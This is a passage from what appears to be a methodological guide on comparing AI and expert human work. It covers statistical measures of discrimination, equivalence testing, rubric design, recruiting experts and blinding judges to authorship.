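$$P = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x - d')\,\Phi(x)^{M-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi(x - d')$ is the height of Dennett's curve at the impression $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that one machine answer falls below $x$. Raising it to the power $M-1$ gives the chance that all the machine answers do. If $d'$ is 0, the formula gives $1/M$, the success rate from guessing. With two options it simplifies to

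$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

because the difference between two such impressions has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$.

To convert the experts' score, we look up 51% with five options in Hacker and Ratcliff's table, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.05. The second formula then gives $\Phi(1.05/\sqrt{2}) = \Phi(0.74)$, or about 77%. If the experts had seen Dennett's answer next to a single machine answer, the model implies that they would have picked it about 77% of the time. The other groups convert in the same way:

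| Judges in the Dennett study | Correct among five | $d'$ | Equivalent between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, as the team predicted | 80% | 2.05 | 93% |
| Experts, actual result | 51% | 1.05 | 77% |
| Experts, without the two nickname questions | 44% | 0.84 | 72% |
| Blog readers | 48% | 0.96 | 75% |
| Online participants | 24% | 0.16 | 55% |

Comparing raw percentages across formats can be misleading. Participants in Garcia and colleagues' study scored 71% and the experts scored 51%, but Garcia's participants were choosing between two labels, "human" and "AI". If they favoured neither label, 71% corresponds to a $d'$ of 1.11, almost the same as the experts'.

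The conversion depends on strong assumptions. Dennett's answers and the machine's must vary by the same amount, and the machine's answers must be independent of each other and equally plausible. But the experts never chose 9 of the 40 machine answers, about one per question. If they could dismiss one answer at a glance, they were choosing among four, and their 51% would be equivalent to 73% in a choice between two. The model also assumes that no tell reveals the author, and the row without the nickname questions shows the effect of one tell. Finally, the conversion averages over questions, even though the experts' $d'$ ranged from 0 on the robot question to about 2 on the one about Chalmers.

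The conversion also depends on the theory of how judges decide. If the experts either recognised Dennett for certain or guessed blindly, 51% correct among five options would be equivalent to 69% between two. That theory is less plausible, since people usually have hunches, but a report should still give the original percentage and number of options along with any $d'$.

#### Why a forced choice helps

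Judges who label works one at a time may lean towards one label. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, readers recognised 154 of 160 human answers but only 112 of 160 AI answers. They were inclined to say "human", so their success rate was 96% on one kind of answer and 70% on the other. For labels, the formula is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of human answers that readers called human, $F$ is the share of AI answers that they called human, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. The result is $1.78 - (-0.52) = 2.30$, which separates the readers' ability to tell the answers apart from their fondness for one label.

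A forced choice between a human and an AI text prevents this problem, because the judge can't call both human. Judges may still favour the first or left-hand option. *Auditory Sketches*, a study of sound recognition, points out that the usual calculation of $d'$ doesn't correct for such habits, so the team should put the options in random order.

### "Not significantly above chance" is not equality

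Suppose 20 judges each see one pair of essays, and 10 pick the human one. This wouldn't show that experts can't tell the difference, because the 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from about 27% to 73%. At the top of that range, they would be as good as the Dennett experts were on the questions without nicknames, and it would be wrong to say that those experts couldn't recognise Dennett.

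A test this small can easily miss a real ability. With 20 guesses, judges need at least 15 correct for a statistically significant result. If their true success rate were 72%, they would fall short about half the time.

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review of whether people can recognise AI-generated content, includes several small studies of this kind. One reported that 45 clinicians "could not distinguish" AI advice from expert advice, with a p-value of 0.27. This means that if the clinicians had no ability to tell the two apart, 27% of such studies would still produce a result at least as far from chance. It doesn't mean that they had no ability. Other studies in the review drew similar conclusions from eight peer reviewers and seven university instructors.

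*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al., 2018) says that a machine reaches human parity if "there is no statistically significant difference" between the quality scores of its translations and people's. This definition is flawed because a team could improve its chances of announcing parity by collecting less data, which makes real differences harder to detect.

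Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, tested the same translations again by asking professional translators which of two versions better conveyed the meaning of the original. For single sentences, they preferred the machine's version 49.5% of the time and the human's 41.4%, with the rest tied, but the difference wasn't significant. For whole news articles, they preferred the human's version by 52% to 37%, a significant difference. In one article, the machine translated the name of a Hong Kong festival as "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "Python Cultural Festival" in the next, an inconsistency that judges can't notice if they see only one sentence at a time.

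### How an equivalence test works

To support a claim of equality, a study needs an *equivalence test*, which checks whether any difference is smaller than a margin that the team fixed in advance. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain the most common version, two one-sided tests. The researchers first choose the smallest difference that would matter. They then test whether the data rule out a difference at least that large in the AI's favour, and whether they rule out one at least that large in the humans' favour. If both tests succeed, the two sides are equivalent within the margin. In practice, the team can simply check that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% risk of error.)

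For preferences with ties, *TextSeal* (2026) gives a convenient formula. Its researchers wanted to show that people liked AI text with a hidden watermark as much as text without one, and set a margin of 5 percentage points. If $\hat p_A$ and $\hat p_B$ are the shares of $N$ judgements that favour each side, then

$$\hat d = \hat p_A - \hat p_B, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p_A + \hat p_B - \hat d^{\,2}}{N}}$$

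and the 90% interval is $\hat d \pm 1.645 \times SE$.

We can apply this to the translators' 208 judgements of single sentences. The machine led by about 8 points, with a standard error of 6.6 points, so the interval runs from 3 points behind to 19 points ahead. This is far from showing equivalence within 5 points. The correct interval is probably even wider, because the formula treats the judgements as independent, although only a few translators made them.

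A claim that the machine is "at least as good" needs only one of the two tests, because it doesn't matter how far ahead the machine might be. The machine would pass on single sentences, where the low end of the interval is 3 points behind. But it was 15 points behind on whole articles, and statistics can't make up for showing judges too little of the work.

A difference can also be statistically significant but unimportant. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), 21 writers used a chatbot to write opinion pieces, and Tabach warned half of them that a detection tool would scan their work. Then 251 judges compared 1,999 pairs of pieces and chose the one in each pair "written by a human". They chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time, and guessing would almost never produce a result that far from 50% over so many comparisons. The 90% interval is about 52% to 56%, so a team that set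 a margin of 10 points around chance could call the two groups both significantly different and practically equivalent. With only 21 writers, though, a few unusual ones could have caused the whole difference.

#### Choosing the margin

A generous margin makes equivalence easy to prove, so the choice of margin needs a reason. Drug regulators conventionally treat two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their average levels in the blood lies between 0.80 and 1.25, but there is no such convention for essays. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this was about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and partly because individual raters typically disagreed by more than 3 points. The second reason is weak, because a 3-point difference in the average of hundreds of essays could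 matter even though two judges may disagree by 10 points on a single essay.

For claims about leading thinkers, the gap between typical and celebrated philosophers would be a better guide to setting the margin. If judges score the celebrated group half a point higher on a five-point scale, a margin of half a point would be far too wide, because typical work could then count as equal to the best. The margin has to be a small fraction of that gap, which requires many more judgements than most of the studies so far have collected.

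### Scales and rubrics

A preference shows which work is better but not by how much. Läubli and colleagues note this limit of ranking translations, but also that judges agree more when they rank them than when they score them. Scores do show the size of the difference if judges use the scale in the same way. On a scale from 1 to 5 with no description of each score, two philosophers who think equally well of an essay may give it different scores.

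An *anchored scale* reduces this problem by attaching a description or a sample to each point. Every point on the Dennett study's scale had its own wording, such as "a lot like what Dennett might say" for 4. For essays, sample works would probably be clearer than adjectives. A 3 might be a competent conference paper that all the judges have read, and a 5 might be an article that changed its field. Translation researchers often adjust each judge's scores to remove differences in generosity, but an adjusted score only shows how a work compares with the others that the judge read. Anchors also preserve some information about the work's absolute quality.

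A *rubric* goes further and divides quality into separate items. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks from ByteDance, usually has 15 to 40 items per task. Each item is a statement that a judge can mark true or false, with a weight from 1 to 10 and a label of essential, important or optional. A second expert reviews every rubric. Separate items make scores easier to reproduce and, unlike an overall mark, show where an answer fell short.

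But the ByteDance researchers kept only tasks with "clearly definable success criteria" and removed those that relied on subjective preference. That filter would exclude many of the best philosophical questions. A language model drafted each task's rubric from the instructions and an expert's reference answer, and experts then revised it. An essay that took an unanticipated approach could lose points for omitting the expected steps and get no credit for its own. The model's draft may also favour the kind of answer that language models tend to write.

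Rubrics can reward polish over insight because polish is easier to put on a checklist. In *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, Jing (2026) imagines a historical report with genuine citations, verified facts and a sound structure, whose central causal claim repeats another historian's without re-examining the counterevidence. The report would pass every check on facts and sources but contain no new historical judgement. Jing also cites research showing that headings, numbering and labels such as "evidence" can make AI-written reports look better organised without adding support for their conclusions.

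Before the study, a team can test whether its rubric rewards presentation over argument. It could make two altered copies of a good human essay. One adds headings and summaries but leaves the argument unchanged, and the other is just as fluent as the original but lacks a crucial premise. If the first copy gains more points than the second loses, the rubric mostly measures presentation.

Bean and colleagues advise researchers to define what they want to measure and to score its components separately. An overall average, like the one in the three-year philosophy study, lets an AI make up for ordinary ideas with tidy prose. A team that cares about originality could require a minimum score on it. The team could also ask judges for an overall judgement before showing them the rubric. If that judgement disagrees with the rubric scores, the rubric has probably left out something the judges value.

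### Which question for which claim

To test the claim that a model's work can't be told from expert work, the team should ask judges a forced-choice question about the work's origin. It should report the judges' success rate, the number of options and $d'$, and use an equivalence test to show that the success rate is close to chance.

A study that claims judges prefer the model's work should ask them to compare whole works and say which is better overall, with ties allowed. Separate questions about each dimension can explain the choice. For example, MFA-trained readers favoured the fine-tuned model far more strongly on style than on quality, a difference that a single question would not have shown.

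To assess the claim that a model matches leading thinkers, judges should compare its work with that of the elite group, and the team should test the result against a margin. Judges should also say whether each work, human or AI, meets a stated standard, such as deserving publication in a leading journal. Their ratings of the human works show how strict they are. If they would accept only 60% of articles that the journal has published, a 55% acceptance rate for the model's essays is impressive because it is close to the rate for published work.

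If the team also wants the judges to guess who wrote each work, it should ask only after they have submitted all their verdicts on quality. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon told expert writers that they had preferred AI texts, many lost confidence in their own taste, and some began to see the purpose of writing as process and intention rather than aesthetic quality. They may have been right to reconsider, but a judge who changes standards partway through a study is no longer answering the team's question.

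## Recruiting experts and getting their best work

Judges can only compare the works they are given. If the human authors wrote in a hurry, for little money or outside their specialty, the AI will look stronger than it is, no matter what the judges are asked.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) gave 49 researchers in natural language processing ten days to write up a project idea, and reviewers scored these ideas alongside a language model's. In a survey afterwards, 37 of the 49 said they had thought of their idea on the spot. On average they placed it in the top 43% of the ideas they had worked on, so the study compared the model's ideas with roughly their median ones rather than the few best ones that researchers become known for.

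*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) followed up by having 43 experts carry out the ideas. Each spent over 100 hours on a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper about the result. Reviewers then scored the work without knowing where the ideas came from. Compared with the scores for the ideas alone, the AI's scores fell more than the human ones on every measure, including novelty, and the AI's earlier lead disappeared. A philosophy study that collected abstracts instead of finished papers would risk overrating the AI in the same way.

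Poor preparation of the AI has the opposite effect. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) asked models to build AI systems for businesses, including one that checks contracts against company policy. The models worked inside a harness, the software that lets a model plan, run code and use tools. In 24 of 42 attempts at the contract task, one part of the harness didn't send another the information about which field would hold the contract, so the finished system couldn't read the document it was supposed to check. Those attempts averaged 0.18 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for the others, and the scores alone wouldn't show that the fault was in the harness rather than the models.

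### Choosing people by their record

A person's job title is a poor guide to whether they can do a task. In the three-year philosophy study, each professor gave one poorly paid answer a year to a question assigned at random, which may have been outside their expertise.

For the imagined study of promises, the team could require each expert to have published two articles on promises or a closely related topic in the past ten years, in journals that outside specialists name before recruitment starts. For the elite group, it could ask 20 specialists to list the most important living contributors to the subject, then invite everyone who appears on at least five lists. Both rules leave out some good people, but another team could apply them and get much the same list.

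Past performance on the task itself is even better evidence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran a four-round persuasion tournament among members of the public and recruited the winners for their main study. Because the tournament was separate, a lucky run in it couldn't inflate anyone's score in the study. They also recruited debaters from world championships and professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 past conversations. Essay prizes with anonymous judging could help find strong performers in philosophy.

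The team should keep a record of everyone it invites. If it invites 60 qualified philosophers and ten accept, those ten may be the ones with the most free time, and comparing their publications with those of the other 50 would give some idea of the bias. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they found them, and whether the recruitment was likely to skew the sample. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that researchers should measure participants' competence and previous use of AI before the study begins, because the study itself may change both.

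### Pay, briefing and practice

Fees in recent studies vary widely. *AwarenessBench* (2026) gave each participant $70 for a test of up to five hours. Hackenburg and colleagues paid canvassers £140 an hour and offered their expert persuaders bonuses of £1,000. A bonus for quality is useful because a flat fee pays authors the same amount however good their work is.

The AI research study discussed below valued its experts' time at $119 an hour. At that rate, an essay that takes a philosopher 60 hours costs $7,140, and two such essays from each of forty philosophers cost about $571,000. The same money would pay ten philosophers to work full-time for 12 weeks on one essay each. The first plan gives a much better picture of the profession, but important papers are written in a way that is closer to the second.

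Money may not be enough to recruit the most distinguished authors, who usually write under their own names for readers they care about. Anonymous judging removes that motive, but the team can restore it by promising to publish every essay under its author's name once judging ends.

Authors also need to know what the judges will look for, how long the work should be and who will read it. The AI's prompt should contain the same information. *AwarenessBench* gave participants a written sheet that covered the expected duration, when to take breaks, which aids they could use (pen and paper, calculators, dictionaries) and which they couldn't. Philosophers will want a longer list of permitted aids, because someone who normally tries out arguments on colleagues isn't at their best if they can't do so.

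Each author should write more than one piece. With a single essay from each philosopher, the team can't tell a weak philosopher from a strong one who had a bad week or drew a question that didn't suit them. In *This House Debates AI*, the language model Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters, about five each. It won 51.2% of them, roughly even with the humans as a group. Because each person debated several times, the researchers could also rank individuals by average score, and the model came sixth of 21.

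### TasteVal: specialists under the same limits as the AI

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) took most of these precautions. They wanted to compare AI models with specialists in AI research on how well they design experiments and draw conclusions from them. Their eight tasks are open-ended problems. In an example they published but did not use, the researcher decides which web pages in nine languages to train a small language model on, and the score depends on how well that model predicts new text.

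The person or model under test only describes the experiments. In every case, the same separate AI agent writes the code, runs it and reports the results, without knowing whether a person or a model is giving the instructions. This prevents a researcher with good ideas from losing to a faster programmer.

The 24 experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each was paid to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review, knowing only the outline of the problem.

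| | Experts | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 24 in all, at least 2 per task | 6 per task for each model |
| Result used | The best attempt on each task | The average over attempts |
| Computing budget | 40 hours on one H100 chip | The same |
| Time limit | 120 hours | The same |
| Typical time taken | 67 hours of work | 48 hours |
| AI help | Coding only, none with design or interpretation | The same coding agent |
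| Average cost of an attempt | $9,123 | $282 for Claude Opus 5.5 |

Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much computing time experts and models need to reach the same score. If the best expert needs 20 hours and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5, the strongest model they tested, had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its final scores, measured as improvement over a deliberately naive solution, were only 14% higher than the experts'. Someone could therefore report from the same runs that the AI was more than twice as good as the experts or slightly better.

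The setting on the AI's side mattered as much as the choice of people. Claude Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning effort, well behind the experts, and 1.29 at its highest. A team that had left the model on the cheap setting would have announced a human victory. (The interval at the highest setting runs from 0.69 to 2.33, so it doesn't establish an AI victory either.)

#### What two or three attempts leave uncertain

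Comparing the best human attempt on each task with the model's average gives the humans an advantage. But with two experts per task, there is a one-in-four chance that both are below the median for their specialty, and with three the chance is one in eight. If scores follow a normal distribution, the better of two attempts varies almost as much as a single attempt, with a standard deviation 0.83 times as large. Averaging over eight tasks removes only some of this luck.

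The published confidence interval doesn't account for that luck. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated it by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the model's runs, but kept the human results fixed. It therefore shows how the multiplier might change with other tasks or further attempts by the model, but not with other experts. They found large differences between the experts they recruited, so the true uncertainty is presumably wider. And since the expected best score rises with the number of people who try, ten experts per task would probably have set a higher baseline.

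The experts may also have needed more practice with the set-up. A monitor rejected an average of 5.6 of each person's proposed experiments, compared with 0.5 of Opus 5.5's, usually because the description was too vague for the coding agent to follow. The rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten hours of computing time and the last ten, so people were learning the rules during the test. Rejected proposals didn't use any of the computing budget. Jaffe and Sherburn don't regard them as clear evidence that the set-up held people back, but a practice task beforehand would have removed the doubt.

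The format also didn't bring out much originality. An AI classifier sorted the submissions by novelty and put none of them, whether from people or models, in its top category, which was for work with a component that doesn't exist in the literature. Most of the experts' submissions (72%) combined known methods. A week or two with a single chip is enough to show sound judgement, but leading researchers are also known for their originality.

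Despite these reservations, this is among the most careful human baselines for open-ended work so far. The result supports the claim that, on problems where a program can score the outcome, Opus 5.5 designs experiments more efficiently than the best of two or three well-prepared specialists. An essay study could copy the recruitment, the paid reading and the shared limits, but it would need judges instead of a program to do the scoring.

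### Debate champions and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues also took care with the human baseline, and recruited far more people. Members of the public had text conversations with a partner who tried to change their minds about a British policy. They weren't told whether the partner was a person or an AI, and they rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

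The 56 elite debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance and held about five practice conversations each. AI still shifted opinions by 6.0 points more than they did. The practice hadn't shown them how persuasive they were, so in a second study the researchers gave debaters a coaching tool that let them review their record, practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at key moments. In that study, the AI's lead was 4.1 points. Because the two figures come from separate studies, coaching may not account for the whole difference, but the result suggests that practice with feedback is worth paying for.

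The researchers also tested the AI when it had to keep to the debaters' pace and message length. Without these limits, it replied almost instantly with messages of nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, it lost 4.2 points and did no better than the coached debaters. Much of its advantage seems to have come from how many factual claims it could fit into a conversation, so a headline like "AI out-argues debate champions" may mislead readers into thinking it won mainly by making better arguments.

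The researchers gave professional canvassers a task close to their real work. They recruited 18 from a British firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Each person the canvassers talked to received £1 and could donate any part of it to the charity. Talking to a canvasser raised donations by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised them by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something unrelated.

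A donation is a real outcome, so nobody had to judge the quality of the conversation. But the canvassers were experienced in a different kind of conversation. In the study they had to type, couldn't paste in prepared text and couldn't start writing a reply until the other person had replied. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions may have slowed the canvassers down and that the results might differ face to face. The study is strong evidence about persuasion by text, because the AI was compared with people who had excellent records and good reasons to try hard.

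Persuasion is also the wrong outcome to measure for most intellectual work, because an essay that changes many readers' minds may still contain a bad argument. The number of claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were largely unable to tell which claims were accurate.

### What "the same conditions" should mean

A philosopher needs far longer than a model, so no single time limit is fair to both. The team therefore has to choose the comparison that suits its claim.

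Equal time limits for the expert and the model are easy to enforce, and they suit work with a real deadline, such as a live debate. For an essay, a short limit would hamper the philosopher, and a three-month limit would leave the model idle for most of that time unless someone had designed a system that could use it. Jaffe and Sherburn could impose equal limits because experiments take hours to run, whether a person or a model designs them.

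An employer might ask how experts and AI compare at *equal cost*. For the price of one expert's attempt in TasteVal, the researchers could have run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and kept the best result, so they think their comparison may understate what AI can do. With essays, it is harder to spend the money usefully, because someone has to find the best one. Takeshita and Matsuda's system writes philosophical commentaries for about a dollar each, so a philosopher's fee of $7,140 would buy more than 7,000 of them.

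Under *natural conditions*, each side works in the way that normally produces its best results. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tests whether AI can do freelance-style projects, and its human standard is work that the original client had accepted. The work was part of a real job, so nobody had to simulate a professional's motives. But researchers know less about how the work was produced, and one client's standards for accepting it may be low or high.

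Natural conditions are the best choice for testing a claim about leading thinkers. If the philosophers have months and colleagues to argue with, the AI should have as many drafts as its developers want, along with search tools and other models as critics. But if a philosopher comments on the AI's drafts, the team should label the result as joint work. The team should also report hours and costs for both sides, so that readers who care about efficiency can compare those too.

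Whatever conditions the team chooses have to be the same for the experts and the models. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the models, since real research seldom comes with a reliable score. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. But the experts could see the score while they worked, and their performance might have dropped just as much without it.

### When the human authors use AI

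A baseline for unaided human work needs some way to prevent participants from using AI. *AwarenessBench* prohibited chatbots, search engines and any other outside help, which relies on participants' honesty. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, which is practical for a 14-minute conversation. It would be very frustrating for someone writing an essay, and wouldn't stop them from retyping a chatbot's text.

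The team can't supervise a philosopher for three months to rule out AI use, but it could ask for notes and a full history of drafts, and then interview each author about the argument. An author who can't explain why a section is there probably didn't write it. These checks will miss someone who got the central idea from a chatbot and developed it alone, so the final report should say "no known AI use".

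Partial permission to use AI is worse than either a ban or unrestricted use. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) collected answers from 424 people who could search with AI tools but were told not to rely on them exclusively. Some may have used AI for every question and others for none, so it is hard to tell whether their average score is a baseline for people working with AI or without it.

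Srivastava and colleagues let participants use the coding assistant Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. Two people attempted each of the seven tasks, with a soft limit of four hours. The researchers compared their results with the average of three attempts by Opus 4.8 working alone.

| Task | Person with AI, lower score | Person with AI, higher score | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
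| Summarising customer calls | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Checking contracts | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline bookings | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions from sales records | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bank customer support | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The AI alone beat the higher human score on one task out of seven, and matched or beat the lower one on five. With only two people per task, whether the AI wins depends largely on whether it is compared with the best human attempt or the average. People do seem to contribute something by asking questions. They found out 83% of what the simulated client wanted this way, while the best model found out 65%.

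The two sides of this comparison used different software, so it doesn't isolate what the person adds to the AI. The people had Claude Code, while the AI working alone had the researchers' own harness, which sometimes lost track of the contract. Opus 4.8 working alone in Claude Code scored between 0.53 and 0.60 on the contract task, on a stricter measure that counts the worst of three attempts at each test case. The two people averaged 0.54. So most of their apparent advantage on that task may have come from the software.

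If the budget allows, the best design compares works by people alone, by AI alone, and by people using the same AI in the same harness. The third group may be the most natural baseline, since many experts now work with AI every day. But it can't support a claim that AI matches human thinkers, because the people in that group used AI too.

### Recent papers and old ones

A team can no longer safely assume that a recent published paper is entirely human work. This makes published papers a risky substitute for a team that can't afford to commission essays. They are otherwise appealing because they are finished work, produced under natural conditions by people with every reason to do their best.

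In *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, Noichl (2026) ran an open-source AI detector on 11,954 papers published since 2021 in two respected open-access journals and two preprint archives. He set the detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of material from 2021 and 2022, almost all of which predates ChatGPT. At that threshold, the estimated AI-generated share for 2026 was about 12%.

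The detector looks for text that has been through an AI model in any form, including translation and polishing, so "AI-generated" overstates the finding. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) describes the 12% as published philosophy involving "some AI assistance". About one percentage point could be false alarms, the detector may miss text from the newest models, and one of the archives had only about a third of its 2026 records available. The exact figure is uncertain, but 8% or 16% would make little difference to a baseline. If 12% of papers involve AI, a random sample of 20 has a 92% chance of including at least one.

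When an expert uses a chatbot, the harm to the study depends on what the chatbot contributed and what the judges are asked. If a philosopher wrote the argument and a chatbot tidied the English, the paper is still a fair example of human reasoning, and a preference test that focuses on the argument is little affected. But in an identification test, a judge who correctly notices the chatbot's phrasing will answer "AI" and be marked wrong, which makes the judges look worse at spotting AI than they are. If a chatbot supplied the argument, the study is partly comparing AI with AI.

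Older papers avoid this problem but are likely to be in the model's training data. If a famous article on promising is there, the replies to it probably are too. The model can then write an essay that answers objections the original author had never heard, and judges may credit it with insights that other philosophers published years ago. Jaffe and Sherburn guarded against the equivalent problem in AI research by inventing new problems, checking that no solutions existed online and keeping the tasks secret.

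| Source of the human works | Could the author have used AI? | Could the model have trained on them? |
|---|---|---|
| Published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 | Very unlikely | Probably |
| Published recently | Yes | Less likely if they appeared after the model's training data ends |
| Commissioned for the study on a new question | Only by getting past the checks | No, if the team keeps them offline |
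| Written before November 2022 but never published or posted | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

Commissioned essays are the best choice for most studies because the team can control the question, the length and the brief. Unpublished essays from before ChatGPT would be a cheap supplement, and the team could give the AI the same questions. Philosophers have plenty of these essays, though often they left them unpublished because they weren't good enough.

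## Hiding authorship and choosing judges

Experiments with false authorship labels suggest that many judges can't ignore what they believe about the author. This is a reason to hide authorship, even though doing so takes a good deal of work.

### What a label does to a judgement

In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), Haverals and Martin took 30 retellings, in English translation, from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one dull incident on a bus in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own version of each from a short instruction, then asked 556 people which version better matched the style, such as Cockney or science fiction. One group saw no author labels, one saw correct labels, and one saw swapped labels. Thirteen language models did the same task.

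| Share choosing GPT-4's version | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

People slightly preferred GPT-4's writing when they didn't know who had written what, and were roughly evenly split when they did. For someone planning a study, the 7.5-point difference matters most, because labelling the texts openly would have lowered the AI's score by that much. Some of the effect may come from Queneau's fame, since the labels named him. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with plainer labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored") and found the same pattern, but only with language models as judges.

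Readers seem to have relied less on the author's name when they could check the text against a rule. One exercise was a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, in this case "e". GPT-4 used the letter nine times. Of the people who saw true labels, 12 out of 31 still chose GPT-4's version, but only 6 out of 33 did when it was labeled as Queneau's. These numbers are small, but they give some reason to hope that specialists who can check an argument will rely less on its author's name.

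Not every experiment finds that an AI label lowers ratings. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 Americans each read one very short story by Claude and were told that a human wrote it, that an AI wrote it, or nothing about the author. Average ratings out of 7 were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label, and the differences weren't significant. However, the study was large enough to detect only medium or larger effects. Participants also never had to choose between a story labeled as human and one labeled as AI, which may be when labels matter most.

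The average also hid differences between readers according to their opinion of AI. Those with a low opinion were more willing to recommend the "human" story, while those with a high opinion showed no such preference. A panel of philosophers as sceptical as those in the three-year study might therefore penalise AI more than the public does.

### The procedure, in order

1. **Give every author the same brief.** This includes anything the team says about AI. The writers whom Tabach warned about a detection tool passed as human slightly more often than the others, so a warning that reaches only some authors can affect the result.
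2. **Match length through the brief.** Authors who know they have 3,000 words can plan for them, whereas cutting an essay afterwards may remove a premise. If the study uses excerpts, the team should cut both sides in the same way. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, trimmed human and AI texts to about 100 words, always starting and ending with a complete sentence.
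3. **Make the format uniform.** This includes headings, notes, spelling, quotation marks, dashes and commas. Models have typographical habits, and Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that AI detectors associated a missing comma before "and" with GPT, a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks with Gemini, and spaces around dashes with Claude.
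4. **Remove identifying references.** Obvious examples are acknowledgements and phrases like "as I argued in 2019", but Dennett's "Dave" and "Jerry" show why someone has to read every essay for less obvious ones. That person can't then serve as a judge.
5. **Don't select by quality on one side only.** If the team submits the best of ten machine essays, the philosophers should also be able to write several and submit the best.
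6. **Randomise the order.** Each judge should get a different order, and in a paired comparison the AI's essay should appear first half the time.
7. **Check that the judges haven't seen the works.** Philosophers present papers at conferences long before they publish them. The team should ask about this after each reading, because a judge may not recognise an essay from its title.
8. **Ask who wrote each work.** This question comes after the last verdict on quality, and judges should be able to answer "don't know".

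Medical researchers face a similar problem when they give one group of patients a placebo. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, asks them to describe how they hid which treatment each patient received and how similar the treatments were in features such as appearance, smell and taste. A team comparing essays can go further by publishing every text before and after editing.

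The team can also check for remaining signs of AI authorship before the judges start. Desai and colleagues found that the latest language models detect AI prose about as well as specialised software, and that they can quote the passages that revealed it. Checking 1,000 documents with one of these models, GPT-6.1 Sol, costs about $27. The team can replace a dash that the model flags, but if it flags the way an essay hedges its claims, the team has to decide whether editing would still be fair.

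### What editing can remove

In fiction and much philosophy, style is part of what makes a work good. An editor who evened out the sentences and cut the jokes from Dennett's answers would have made them harder to recognise but less representative of his writing. Heavy editing also tends to help whichever side wrote worse prose, so the judges would no longer be comparing what each side wrote.

Rewriting may not hide the author. For *IdeaLens* (2026), a study of how to detect AI ideas, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote short stories, and 17 people wrote their own versions from outlines without seeing the originals, so the prose in those versions was all human. When Desai and colleagues tested language models on such stories, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI 98% of the time. Gemini 4 Argon, another strong model, did so only 30% of the time, so the clues aren't obvious to every reader, but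 copy-editing wouldn't remove them.

A reasonable limit on editing is to change only what a copy-editor could change without asking the author. If the team wants to edit more heavily, it can show the original essays to one group of judges and the heavily edited ones to another. If the AI does better in the edited version but judges can still identify its essays just as accurately, the editing has probably made the human essays worse rather than hidden who wrote them.

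### How to use the judges' guesses

The judges' guesses show how well the blinding worked. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* describes several ways to summarise such answers. One of them, Bang's index, is simple to calculate:

$$B = \frac{n_{\text{right}} - n_{\text{wrong}}}{n_{\text{right}} + n_{\text{wrong}} + n_{\text{unsure}}}$$

The measure of how well judges guess authorship is 0 if right and wrong guesses balance and 1 if everyone guesses right. The team should calculate it separately for human and AI essays, because judges may guess one label more often than the other.

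It is tempting to use the guesses to test for prejudice as well, by comparing the preferences of judges who guessed right and wrong. Imagine that 100 judges each compare one AI essay with one by a philosopher:

| | Guessed right | Guessed wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI's essay | 15 | 35 |
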